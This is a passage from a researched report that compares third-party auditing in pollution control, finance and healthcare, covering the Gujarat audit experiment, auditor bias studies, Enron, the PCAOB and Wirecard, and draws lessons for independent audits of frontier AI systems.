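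The two organisations also measured different things. TRUSTe's privacy seal did not restrict how much email a site sent or what software it offered, so some of the 50 sites may have met its criteria. Edelman used the broader measure because visitors tended to read the seal as a general sign of good business practice. A certificate can therefore mislead even when the certifier applies its own rules correctly.

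A rival seal from BBBOnLine had stricter entry requirements, and only 3 of its 287 certified sites were untrustworthy. Edelman considers it a better model, but the evidence is thin. The certified sites' advantage over uncertified sites was not statistically significant. Among sites with downloads or forms, certified sites were estimated to be less trustworthy than uncertified ones, though this difference was not significant either. The scheme also had a backlog of applicants and later stopped accepting new ones.

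AI audits won't necessarily produce the same result, because leading AI developers are few and attract far more scrutiny than an ordinary website did in 2006. But the conditions that produced it could recur wherever companies choose whether to seek a certificate, pay the certifier and supply most of the evidence themselves.

### Whether people notice what a certificate covers

People respond to flaws they can see. Chen and Sundar (2023), in *Is this AI trained on Credible Data?*, found that evidence of carefully labelled training data raised users' trust in an AI system, but not when the system showed bias. To judge hidden flaws, users have to understand what the certifier examined.

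The Swiss label set no standard for the accuracy of an AI system's answers, but 55% of participants in the survey by Scharowski and colleagues agreed that it addressed their concerns about AI. Some interviewees noticed the omission and warned that a label without accuracy figures could encourage "blind trust". The interviewees had more difficulty with the wording of the criteria. Eleven of the 12 felt that the definition of "security" matched what they had in mind, but only two felt the same about "fair user interaction".

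A more detailed label can raise trust further without giving people better grounds for it. In their second experiment, Almeida and colleagues compared a plain certificate with one that listed seven requirements for trustworthy AI. The longer version increased trust in the system's competence by another 0.55 points, although it did not report how well the system had met each requirement.

People misunderstand outside checks in fields other than AI too. *Using certifications to signal trustworthiness* (2023) surveyed 192 people about an Austrian quality seal for charities and found that their expectations of it were high and partly exaggerated.

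The limits of an AI audit, such as black-box access or a test period of only a few days, would matter much more than the wording of a label. No published experiment appears to have shown people AI audits that differ only in these limits and measured whether their trust changed. A useful experiment of this kind would include an audit with serious adverse findings. A certificate can't convey such findings because, as Scharowski and colleagues point out, a missing label might mean that a product failed its audit or that nobody audited it.

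### From attitudes to behaviour

No published study appears to track what users of generative AI do before and after a real audit, either. In the experiments, researchers showed participants a label or certificate and measured their reactions within minutes, and participants knew they would not have to rely on the system. Outside an experiment, many users might never hear of an audit, given that 83% of respondents to the University of Melbourne and KPMG survey did not know of any law or policy that applied to AI in their own country.

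Greater trust might not change how many people use AI, either. In the same survey, 66% used AI regularly but only 46% were willing to trust it, according to Melbourne Business School. Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026), based on 3,152 US adults, found that use had risen significantly in a year while trust stayed low and largely unchanged. An audit might instead affect how carefully people use a model, such as whether they check its answers or give it medical records. Researchers could measure this by comparing these habits between users who had read a real audit's findings and users who had not.

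The studies also sampled the general public, whereas a hospital or bank choosing a model can assign staff to read the full audit report and question the auditor. These buyers may be more like lenders who rely on audited accounts than like people looking at a logo.

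## Experiments on who chooses and pays the auditor

The experiments on labels measured how people react to a certificate. Testing whether a different way of hiring auditors makes their reports more truthful requires real auditors and an independent measurement of what they report on. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe a two-year randomised experiment that had both. They ran it with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India.

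### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1996 the Gujarat High Court ordered factories with a high potential to pollute to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant in the study's category hired and paid a private audit firm. The firm visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and sent its report to the plant and the regulator. The rules were strict on paper. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify firms that filed false reports.

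Plants, auditors and the regulator nevertheless all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers left 240 of them under the usual system and changed four things for the other 233:

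1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditor's measurements, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
4. In the second year, the fee depended on how closely the auditor's readings matched those of the colleges. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

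Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated measurements at a sample of plants under the usual system. The auditors of those plants did not know that their measurements could be repeated. The table compares the two groups. "Just under the limit" means between 75% and 100% of the legal maximum, and particulates are the soot and dust in chimney gases.

| Measure | Usual system | Reformed system |
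|---|---|---|
| Particulate readings just under the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings just under the limit, according to the colleges | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as compliant | 29% | 5% |

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the particulate limit, but the colleges found that 59% exceeded it. A reading just under the limit is easy to invent and unlikely to attract attention. The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%.

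Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, including 15 of the 34 firms active in the second year. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports across the two systems and found that firms reported compliance 18 percentage points less often at the reformed plants. The same firms reported differently when their terms of employment changed, so the improvement did not come from more honest firms joining the scheme.

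About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the reformed plants. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by the research network behind the experiment, puts the fall at 28%. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The size of the fall also depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the usual system. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the fall shrank to 0.11 standard deviations, although they give reasons to think those readings were genuine.

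The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the plants that cleaned up were mainly the worst polluters. These plants had the most to fear from an honest report, since the regulator threatened closure or cut off power in over 70% of cases where a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold, compared with less than 10% for plants just above the limit. More truthful audits seem to have reduced pollution where a regulator was ready to act on them.

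### Which part of the reform worked

The plants received the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed, though it offers some clues. Reported pollution at the reformed plants jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when pay for accuracy began, with no similar jump under the usual system. There is also tentative evidence that auditors became more accurate at ordinary plants after the colleges had checked their work there. But the researchers did not randomise the timing of either change, so something else may explain these results.

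Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the reform depend on one another. An auditor whom nobody checks can pocket a higher fee or pass some of it back to the plant. If plants still choose their auditors, auditors benefit from a reputation for leniency even with some checks. And random assignment achieves little if the fee doesn't cover the cost of taking measurements. A government that copied only the random assignment for AI audits could not count on an 80% reduction in false reports.

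Gujarat adopted only part of the package. According to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief by a funder of the experiment, the regulator introduced random assignment and fixed fees in 2015, after waiting three years for court approval. By 2019 it had not introduced repeat measurements at the plants, and officials were reviewing the auditors' reports themselves. 3ie suggests that a lack of money or staff and the influence of existing auditors may have prevented full adoption. Neither 3ie nor J-PAL reports whether auditors have stayed as honest under the partial version.

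Two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, considered similar schemes but continued to let companies certify themselves. In 2025 India's central government issued rules under which registered environmental auditors are assigned at random, according to a summary by the legal information site TaxTMI. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* argues that India also needs pooled fees and repeat audits by regulators, two features of the original experiment.

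No one appears to have repeated the full Gujarat experiment elsewhere, but an Italian reform provides better evidence on the effect of who chooses the auditor. Until 2011, mayors chose the auditors of their own towns' budgets. The government then switched to random assignment as part of an austerity package. According to Accounting Today's *Study finds selecting auditors randomly leads to financial improvement*, the package's other measures took effect at once, but each town switched to random assignment only when its current auditor's term ended. Researchers could therefore compare towns that had switched with towns that had not.

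Vannutelli (2022), in *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, used this difference in timing and found that towns with randomly assigned auditors ran larger budget surpluses and repaid more debt, mainly because they raised more tax. The effect was largest where auditors had been most at risk of capture by the mayor. It was also larger where the new auditors had more expertise, so random assignment could do harm if it replaced a knowledgeable auditor with a less capable one. But the study measured the towns' finances, which are only indirect evidence of whether the audits became more truthful.

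### How far a pollution reading resembles a judgement about a model

A pollution reading is a number with a legal limit, and a second team can check it by measuring the same chimney a few days later with the same equipment. Some of the work in an AI audit can be checked in a similar way. If an auditor reports that a model refused 95% of requests for help with a biological weapon, another team could repeat a random fifth of the tests on the same version. Large differences would expose invented or careless results, as long as the developer kept that version available and unchanged.

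A conclusion that the safeguards are adequate is much harder to check. It depends on which attacks the auditor tried, how much help counts as dangerous and how skilled the likely attackers are, so two honest teams could disagree. Paying auditors for accuracy could even backfire here, because an auditor who found an unusual attack would look inaccurate if the second team missed it. Auditors might then learn to report whatever they expected the second team to find.

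Random assignment also needs enough auditors. Forty-two firms took part in the first year in Gujarat, all certified to do roughly the same job. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on evaluating the safety of frontier AI, and their organisations specialise. SecureBio, for example, assesses biological risks, while Apollo Research concentrates on deception by models. Auditors would have to be drawn at random from the organisations qualified for the particular audit, and in some fields there might be only one or two. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in complex settings, where auditors need time to get to know a client.

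### Bias without corruption

Much of the false reporting in Gujarat looks deliberate, since auditors could hardly have reported so many readings just under the limit by accident. Where the work calls for judgement, an auditor may also favour a client without realising it. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman studied this unconscious bias in three experiments in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (2010).

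In the first experiment, 139 professional auditors from a Big Four accountancy firm read five short cases in which a company had accounted for a difficult item in a questionable way. Half were told to imagine that the company had hired them as its auditor, and half that they worked for an outside investor. The auditors "hired" by the company approved its accounting 29% of the time, compared with 21% for the others, even though nobody's pay or career depended on the answer. The auditors also had reasons to be careful, because the consent form mentioned bias and they had recently come from Arthur Andersen, the audit firm that collapsed after the Enron scandal. The experiment shows that the imagined client affected the auditors' judgement, but not which group judged better, because the cases had no clear right answer.

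The second experiment tested whether a reward for accuracy would remove the bias. Its 112 participants, recruited through newspapers and university noticeboards, worked in groups of four, with a buyer and a seller of a fictional company and an adviser for each. The advisers gave their clients an opinion on the price, then wrote a valuation that only the experimenter would see. They were told to be as impartial as possible in this valuation and offered a $3 bonus for coming within $3 million of an expert panel's figure.

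The panel had valued the company at $14 million. The sellers' advisers privately valued it at $17.6 million on average and the buyers' advisers at $9.8 million, although they had all read the same information. Advisers on a flat fee were not significantly less biased than those who earned more if their client got a good price or those who hoped for further work. The advisers also underestimated their own bias. Buyers' advisers thought their role had lowered their valuations by about $0.1 million, but those valuations averaged $4.2 million below the panel's.

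A third experiment with another 112 people varied how well the advisers knew their clients. Although all the advisers received a flat fee, the sellers' advisers still gave higher private valuations than the buyers' advisers, at $16.5 million against $11.3 million. Advisers who never met their client seemed less biased, but the difference was not statistically significant. More than half of the advisers bet that their valuation was within $1.5 million of the experts' figure, but only a quarter were right.

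These results may overstate how biased professional auditors are. The advisers in the last two experiments were not auditors, and their first task was openly to help one side. The bonus was small, and nobody risked being sued or losing a licence. Moore and colleagues also acknowledge that some participants may have wanted their private answers to match what they had already told their clients.

Whether auditors are corrupt or unconsciously biased affects which remedies are likely to work. Corrupt auditors know the truth and hide it, so they may stop if repeat tests make them likely to be caught or if they would earn more by reporting honestly. Biased auditors believe what they report, so the threat of prosecution gives them little reason to change. In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) call the process that leads to such bias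 "moral seduction" and argue that professionals are often unaware of how far conflicts of interest have compromised them.

Changing who pays for an AI audit may not be enough to prevent bias, since even the advisers on flat fees favoured their clients. An evaluator who spends weeks with a developer's staff and hopes to work with them again could come to sympathise with the company's point of view, whoever pays. One response would be to have a second team judge the same evidence without seeing the first team's conclusion or dealing with the company.

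### Who else could pay for AI audits

AI evaluators currently depend on philanthropy and on payments from the developers they assess. Brundage and colleagues list several alternatives, each of which would weaken some conflicts of interest and create others.

An insurer that covers an AI developer will lose money if an audit understates the risk, so it has good reason to hire a demanding auditor. It has less reason to investigate losses it wouldn't have to cover, such as those beyond the policy's limit in a catastrophe, or those from harms for which no victim could sue. Some insurers have also asked governments to let them exclude AI risks from their policies, which would remove their reason to pay for audits of those risks.

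A pool run by a regulator would be closest to the Gujarat scheme. Developers would pay into it, and the regulator would appoint the auditors and set their fees, so auditors would not have to please a company to win their next contract. This option has the most direct experimental support, though the Gujarat scheme combined the pool with random assignment and repeat measurements. But auditors will work less thoroughly if the regulator sets fees too low, and a government that wants its own AI companies to succeed might prefer lenient auditors.

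An industry-wide levy could raise money for audits before a regulator builds an audit programme. Brundage and colleagues think even a small levy could pay for a substantial expansion of AI auditing. A single developer could not easily punish an auditor by withholding money. But if an industry body managed the fund, the audited companies would together control the auditors' income, and they might all prefer undemanding audits. An independent administrator would reduce this risk.

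Customers such as banks and hospitals could pay for audits, since they want to know about flaws that could hurt them. Credit ratings provide some encouraging evidence for this approach. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of two rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the company-paid agency had more business at stake. But AI customers would benefit from audits that other customers bought, so too few might offer to pay. Customers also have little reason to pay for tests of dangers that mainly threaten other people, and most could not make a developer open its internal records.

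Philanthropists can fund tests and research that have no commercial buyer, and their grants can let an evaluator refuse developers' money altogether. But these grants may be too small or too short-lived to support regular audits of a whole industry, and evaluators may hesitate to reach conclusions that disappoint a major donor. Developers may also distrust an evaluator whose funders have campaigned for stricter regulation.

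None of these arrangements would by itself stop developers from controlling access to their models or the publication of results. Raji and colleagues cite the consultancy ORCAA's audit of HireVue, a hiring software company, where HireVue's control over publication led to conflicting accounts of the work. An independent payer would therefore also need to secure rights to access the models and publish the results.

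Brundage and colleagues lean towards having insurers and regulators pay auditors, but do not yet recommend any arrangement. There is little evidence on how well the alternatives work, and they call for urgent research. In the meantime, they want disclosure of auditors' financial ties, standard terms that make it harder to shop for a favourable auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers.

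There are too few frontier developers for an experiment on the scale of Gujarat's. Researchers could instead randomise parts of an audit, for example by giving the same evidence to several teams and telling only some of them that the developer was their client.

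## The record of financial auditing

Financial auditing has the longest record of outsiders checking what companies say about themselves. US law has required listed companies to publish audited accounts since the 1930s, and the companies still pay their auditors. The same arrangement led to widespread false reporting by pollution auditors in Gujarat. In finance, however, professional standards, lawsuits and inspections push auditors to report honestly, and researchers have decades of data on the results.

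### How an audit of accounts works

At a typical large company, managers prepare the accounts and answer for their accuracy. Internal auditors check during the year that staff follow company procedures. The audit committee, a group of board members, appoints the external auditor, agrees the fee and hears about any dispute between the auditor and management. The external auditor then gives an opinion on whether the accounts follow the accounting rules and present the business fairly.

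The auditor starts by setting a materiality threshold, the size of error that could change an investor's decision. A common rule of thumb is 5% of pre-tax profit, or $5 million here. A smaller error can still be material if, for example, it turns a loss into a profit.

The amount of testing depends on how good the company's own controls are. Textbooks express this as a product of three probabilities:

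Audit risk = P(a material error arises) × P(the company's controls miss it) × P(the auditor's tests miss it)

Suppose there is a 50% chance that a material error arises in a company's accounts and a 40% chance that the company's controls miss it. To keep the overall risk of an undetected error at 5%, the auditor's tests can miss at most 25% of the errors that get past the controls. If the controls turn out to be useless, the tests can miss at most 10%, which takes considerably more work. Auditors estimate the first two probabilities by judgement, so the result is only a rough guide.

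Auditors test controls by sampling. If a manager must approve every payment, the auditor might pick 59 payments at random and look for the approval. If 5% or more of all payments lacked approval, the chance of finding it on all 59 would be below 5%.

Auditors also sample the figures themselves. Suppose customers owe the manufacturer $200 million. The auditor can pick individual dollars at random from that total, which makes large invoices more likely to come up, and ask the customers who owe them to confirm the debts. If $5 million of the total is fictitious, a sample of 119 dollars has a 95% chance of including at least one fictitious dollar. But the auditor still has to recognise it as fictitious, and a larger sample doesn't help if someone at the company is forging the customers' replies.

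At the end of an audit, the auditor issues a clean opinion, a qualified opinion that names an exception, an adverse opinion, or a statement that it could not reach an opinion. A clean opinion gives reasonable assurance, which the standards describe as a high but not absolute level of confidence. The standards don't define that level as a percentage.

### Lower borrowing costs

Many private companies in the US can choose whether to have an audit, so researchers can compare audited companies with unaudited ones. Michael Minnis did this in *The Value of Financial Statement Verification in Debt Financing* (2011), using a large database of private companies' accounts. After controlling for other differences, Minnis found that audited companies paid interest rates about 0.69 percentage points lower, which would save $69,000 a year on a $10 million loan. Audited accounts also predicted a company's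 future cash flows better, which suggests that the audits improved the figures as well as reassuring lenders.

The companies chose whether to have an audit, however, and well-run companies may be more willing to face one. *Voluntary Audits versus Mandatory Audits* (Lennox and Pittman, 2011) found that after the UK stopped requiring audits for many private companies in 2004, those that kept their audits received better credit ratings, even though they were checked no more than before. Those that dropped their audits received worse ratings. Lenders had learned something about the companies from the choice itself, so part of the discount that Minnis found is probably a reward for volunteering. A law that requires audits removes this signal, but it also covers the companies with the most to hide.

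Untrustworthy sites were more likely to seek TRUSTe's privacy seals. One likely reason financial audits differ is that lenders read the accounts closely and lose their own money if the figures are false.

### Who finds fraud

Auditors look much less effective when researchers ask who uncovers fraud. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales traced how 216 alleged frauds at large US companies came to light between 1996 and 2004. Employees revealed 17% of them, the media and industry regulators 13% each, and auditors 10%.

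External auditors do even worse in *Occupational Fraud 2024*, a report by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners on 1,921 cases that its members investigated. Tips exposed 43% of the frauds, internal auditors 14% and external auditors 3%, although more than four-fifths of the victims had external audits. Most of the cases involved theft by staff, and the median loss was $145,000, which would usually be far below a large company's materiality threshold.

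Both studies leave out frauds that audits prevented. If an auditor makes a company correct its figures before publication, there may be no fraud to count, and some managers never attempt fraud because they expect an audit. The studies also leave out frauds that nobody found, which makes auditors look more effective than they are.

*How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?*, a later paper by Dyck, Morse and Zingales, estimates that only about a third of corporate frauds come to light in normal times. When the audit firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, its former clients had to hire new auditors and came under unusually close scrutiny. The paper bases its estimate on how often fraud surfaced at these companies compared with others. If the extra scrutiny also missed some frauds, the share that comes to light is even lower.

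### The expectation gap

Auditors in the US must plan their work to find material misstatements, including those caused by fraud, but they promise only reasonable assurance. Many people still read a clean opinion as a guarantee that a company's managers are honest. Accountants call this difference between what the public expects and what auditors deliver the expectation gap. The dispute dates back at least to 1896, when an English judge called the auditor "a watch-dog, but not a bloodhound" in a case about auditors who had accepted a manager's false figures for a cotton mill's stock.

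Auditors have an interest in blaming the gap on readers. Brenda Porter tested that explanation in a New Zealand survey published in 1993. She attributed 34% of the gap to unreasonable expectations, 16% to auditors who fell short of existing standards, and 50% to duties that the public could reasonably expect but the standards did not impose. On these figures, explaining audits better to the public would close only about a third of the gap.

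### Enron and Arthur Andersen

Enron, an energy company, hid debts and losses in partnerships, some run by its own finance chief. Accounting rules at the time let a company leave such a partnership out of its accounts if independent investors supplied at least 3% of the capital and met certain other conditions. Much of the outside money at one partnership, Chewco, was not really independent. When Enron corrected its accounts in November 2001, it erased more than half a billion dollars of past profits. It filed for bankruptcy a few weeks later.

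Arthur Andersen had approved those accounts. In 2000 it earned $25 million from Enron for auditing and $27 million for other services. Investigators appointed by Enron's board found that Andersen had also received $5.7 million for advice on Chewco and another group of partnerships, so it was auditing transactions it had helped design. Andersen partners met in February 2001 to discuss whether to keep Enron as a client. They noted that its fees could reach $100 million a year, and kept Enron. One of Andersen's internal experts had objected to Enron's accounting, and in March, after Enron complained, Andersen took the expert off the account.

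The wider evidence on consulting fees is mixed, although the case made them look like the obvious cause. Mark DeFond, K. Raghunandan and K. R. Subramanyam found that auditors with higher consulting fees were no less likely to warn that a struggling client might fail. Richard Frankel, Marilyn Johnson and Karen Nelson linked these fees to signs that companies were manipulating their profits. Companies choose how much advice to buy from their auditors, so neither result shows what the fees cause.

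Andersen's staff shredded Enron documents as an investigation approached, and a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in June 2002. Clients left, and Andersen stopped auditing listed companies that August. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because the jury instructions were faulty, but this was too late to save the firm. Andersen had employed about 85,000 people, and its Houston team had pleased Enron despite the risk of losing all the firm's other business. Andersen's collapse left only four large audit firms, which makes it harder for governments to threaten another one with closure.

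### Inspecting the auditors

Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The law barred auditors from selling listed clients several other services, including bookkeeping and internal auditing. It made independent directors responsible for hiring and paying the auditor, and it required the lead audit partner to be replaced after five years. Managers must now assess their company's financial controls, and at larger companies the external auditor gives a separate opinion on them. The law also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets standards for auditors, inspects their work and can fine or ban them. Listed companies and brokers fund the board through compulsory fees.

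There is reasonable evidence that inspections improve audits. *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* (DeFond and Lennox, 2017) compared changes at audit firms that inspectors had criticised more heavily with changes at firms they had criticised less. After heavier criticism, auditors issued more adverse opinions on clients' controls. They issued more of these opinions to clients whose accounts contained misstatements, so they weren't simply becoming stricter with everyone. Their fees also rose, which suggests they were doing more work.

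In *Real Effects of PCAOB International Inspections*, Nemit Shroff studied foreign companies whose auditors came under PCAOB inspection. After the PCAOB published its report on an auditor, that auditor's clients raised more outside finance and invested more than comparable companies. But inspectors didn't choose firms or countries at random in either study. An audit firm might already have been planning to improve when the inspectors criticised it, and economic conditions might have changed in the countries they visited.

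Audit firms can also prepare for the inspection instead of doing better audits. KPMG hired former PCAOB employees and obtained leaked lists of the audits inspectors planned to examine. Its staff then revised the paperwork for some of those audits. KPMG paid $50 million in 2019 to settle charges over this and over cheating on internal training exams.

### Deficiency rates and the PCAOB's present status

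Inspectors record a serious deficiency, known as a Part I.A finding, when an audit firm signed its opinion without enough evidence to support it. The company's accounts may still have been correct. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) reports the share of inspected audits with such a finding at the six largest US firms.

| Audit firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
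|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

The combined rate for the first four firms, the Big Four, was 8% in 2025. Smaller firms tend to do worse. The PCAOB put the rate for all inspected firms at 39% in 2024, when the Big Four's was 20%. Inspectors found faults in 66% of the brokerage firm audits they inspected in 2025, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026). Inspectors choose audits largely by risk, so none of these rates applies to audits in general. A change in how they choose could also change the rates even if audit quality stayed the same.

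The Big Four's improvement coincided with upheaval at their regulator, the PCAOB. George Kramer, a lawyer who worked there for 12 years, describes it in *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026). In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the PCAOB, but the Senate removed that clause. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the PCAOB, then replaced all but one of its board members and cut its budget and staff.

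Based on the trend since 2022, Kramer calculates an expected rate of about 17% for 2025 and finds that the drop to 8% is very unlikely to be due to chance. The dates of the four reports also span nine weeks, whereas the previous year's reports all had the same date. Kramer suspects that some firms persuaded the board or the SEC to remove findings, but acknowledges that this is speculation about a confidential process. EY, which had the steepest fall, credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. The PCAOB's new chair and the SEC's chief accountant both used to work at EY, and Kramer wants confirmation that they took no part in any challenge by the firm.

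The Big Four's deficiency rate was also low in 2020, at 12%, according to *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year* (Ho, 2025), so the latest figure looks less unusual. *Audit Deficiency Rates Getting Better, PCAOB Says* (Bramwell, 2026) describes how the PCAOB's staff also reported improvement across a broad range of firms. Internationally, however, regulators from 52 jurisdictions reported in a 2025 survey that the share of inspected audits with at least one finding had grown since 2022, according to Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems*.

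The PCAOB still inspects audit firms, but it punishes them less. In 2025, it completed 28 enforcement actions over audits before its chair left in July and five afterwards, according to Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity*. Demetrios Logothetis, who became chair in February 2026, plans to revamp the inspections (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections*). A new standard for audit firms' own quality control takes effect on December 15, 2026, and could become the basis for future inspections, according to the Journal of Accountancy. If inspectors shift from individual audits to firms' procedures, deficiency rates will be harder to compare with those of earlier years.

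### Wirecard, a failure after reform

The European Union tightened its rules on auditors in 2014, and Germany set up a new audit regulator in 2016. Neither prevented the collapse of Wirecard, a German payments company that joined the country's main share index in 2018. EY had approved its accounts for about a decade.

Wirecard claimed that partner companies abroad earned much of its profit and that the proceeds sat in trust accounts at banks in Asia. In June 2020, its auditor, EY, refused to sign the 2019 accounts because it could not confirm that €1.9 billion of this money existed. Two banks in the Philippines said the documents showing the deposits were false, and Wirecard filed for insolvency within days. Checking deposits directly with the bank is one of the most basic steps in an audit, but the *Financial Times* reported that for three years EY had not done this for money supposedly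 held at a bank in Singapore, and had relied on documents from Wirecard and a trustee instead.

*Financial Times* journalists, who had less access than EY, had published doubts about Wirecard's accounts since 2015. Germany's financial regulator responded in 2019 by temporarily banning investors from betting against the shares and by filing a criminal complaint against two of the reporters. KPMG, which Wirecard had hired to investigate the newspaper's allegations, reported in April 2020 that it could not verify the deposits. Unlike EY, which had approved the accounts year after year, KPMG had a specific suspicion to test. In 2023 the audit regulator fined EY €500,000 and barred it for two years from taking on new listed companies and similar clients in Germany.

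### Accountants move into AI assurance

In October 2026 the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) and a start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), announced a joint certification for AI systems and agents. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that they call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risks of such systems. The certification is in a pilot phase, and the Journal of Accountancy, the AICPA's magazine, expects a full launch in early 2027.

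The certification consists of a SOC 2 examination and AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents. In a SOC 2 examination, an accountant checks a technology supplier's controls over areas such as security and privacy. *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* explains that AIUC-1 has more than 50 controls in six areas. It covers risks that SOC 2 leaves out, such as agents taking unauthorised actions. Assessors test the agents themselves and repeat the tests every quarter, according to Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*. Like a financial audit, the certification combines tests with checks on controls, and quarterly retesting suits a product that changes often.

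Most of the people promoting the certification stand to earn money from it. The AICPA represents the accountants who would sell the examinations. AIUC wrote the standard and sells insurance for AI agents. It raised $15 million from investors including a co-founder of Anthropic, according to Fortune (2025). Avani Desai, who calls the joint offering "a promising step", runs Schellman, the first firm accredited to audit companies against AIUC-1. Two of Brundage's 47 co-authors on *Frontier AI Auditing* work for AIUC. As an insurer, AIUC has a reason to want strict audits, but a company that sells certificates benefits when more applicants pass.

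The accounting half of the offering has its own problems. Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know* reports that some technology vendors now promise "fast and easy" SOC reports, which has raised doubts about their credibility. The AICPA is also rewriting the SOC 2 criteria and will take comments until January 15, 2027, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (2026). The certification is aimed at businesses that buy AI agents, and passing would provide little evidence about whether a frontier model could help someone build a weapon.

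### What carries over to frontier AI

Financial auditors routinely read commercially sensitive contracts, ledgers and board minutes, and they publish only a conclusion. Raji and colleagues found that every audit system they surveyed in other fields gave auditors some way to get confidential information, which outside assessors of AI often lack. The Wirecard case shows that auditors also need to get evidence directly from its source. An AI auditor, for example, could draw logs from the system that serves customers instead of accepting a copy the developer has prepared.

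The separate opinion on controls would also be useful for AI, because it would let readers distinguish a good result from reliable controls. A company's accounts can be correct this year even though its controls are weak, perhaps because the auditor caught the errors. Likewise, a model could pass every refusal test even though the developer had no reliable way to stop the release of the next model if it failed them.

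Brundage and colleagues want a non-profit "auditor of auditors" for AI, modelled on the PCAOB. Governments would have final approval of its standards, and it could revoke an auditor's accreditation. The studies of inspections support the idea. But the PCAOB's recent history suggests that such a body would need protection from sudden changes to its board and budget, and the KPMG leak shows why it should keep secret which audits it plans to inspect.

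AI has no settled equivalent of accounting standards. A financial auditor can add up errors in dollars and compare the total with a threshold. There is no agreement on how many successful attacks on a model's safeguards would be material, or on how to weigh one recipe for a pathogen against a thousand pieces of bad medical advice. People also use "AI audit" and "AI assurance" for several different types of work, according to a report described in Accounting Today's *Accountants well positioned to meet growing demand for AI assurance*.

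Sampling is also harder in AI audits. A ledger lists every transaction of a year that has ended, so an auditor can draw a random sample and calculate what it might have missed. There is no such list of the requests a model might receive, and attackers search for the rare ones that work. The model may also change after the audit. Brundage and colleagues propose that each finding include the conditions under which it holds and lapse automatically when they no longer apply.

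Financial auditors also know roughly what a bad audit could cost them. Investors can sue over false accounts under established law, although some countries limit the damages. When Wirecard collapsed, German law capped an auditor's liability for a negligent audit of a listed company at €4 million. No comparable body of law covers what a hospital could recover from a firm that carelessly approved an AI model, or whether the hospital's patients could recover anything. Until courts or legislators settle this, insurers will struggle to price cover for AI auditors, and careful firms have a reason to offer only narrow conclusions with limited assurance.

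## The record of inspection and accreditation in healthcare

Hospitals constantly check their own work. Committees of doctors, nurses and managers review unexpected deaths, track infections and medication errors, and rewrite procedures that have failed. Outside inspectors check whether hospitals have these processes and whether staff follow them. An AI developer's own testers and an outside auditor divide the work in a similar way. Healthcare also offers a kind of evidence that financial auditing cannot, because researchers can count patient deaths.

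### How outsiders inspect an American hospital

A US hospital must meet federal health and safety conditions to receive payment from Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over. A state agency can inspect the hospital at public expense, or the hospital can pay a private accreditor approved by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare. About 75% of hospitals choose a private accreditor, according to *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa and colleagues, 2018). The Joint Commission, a non-profit organisation, has more than 80% of this market. It charged about $18,000 per inspection in 2015, plus an annual fee, according to Advisory Board (2018), a healthcare research company.

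Joint Commission inspectors visit hospitals unannounced every 18 to 36 months. They read records, question staff and watch them wash their hands and handle medicines. Like other accreditors, they mostly check whether a hospital has the right people, equipment and procedures, and pay less attention to how its patients fare. The hospital must correct the failings they record. If serious ones persist, it can lose its accreditation, which puts its Medicare income at risk.

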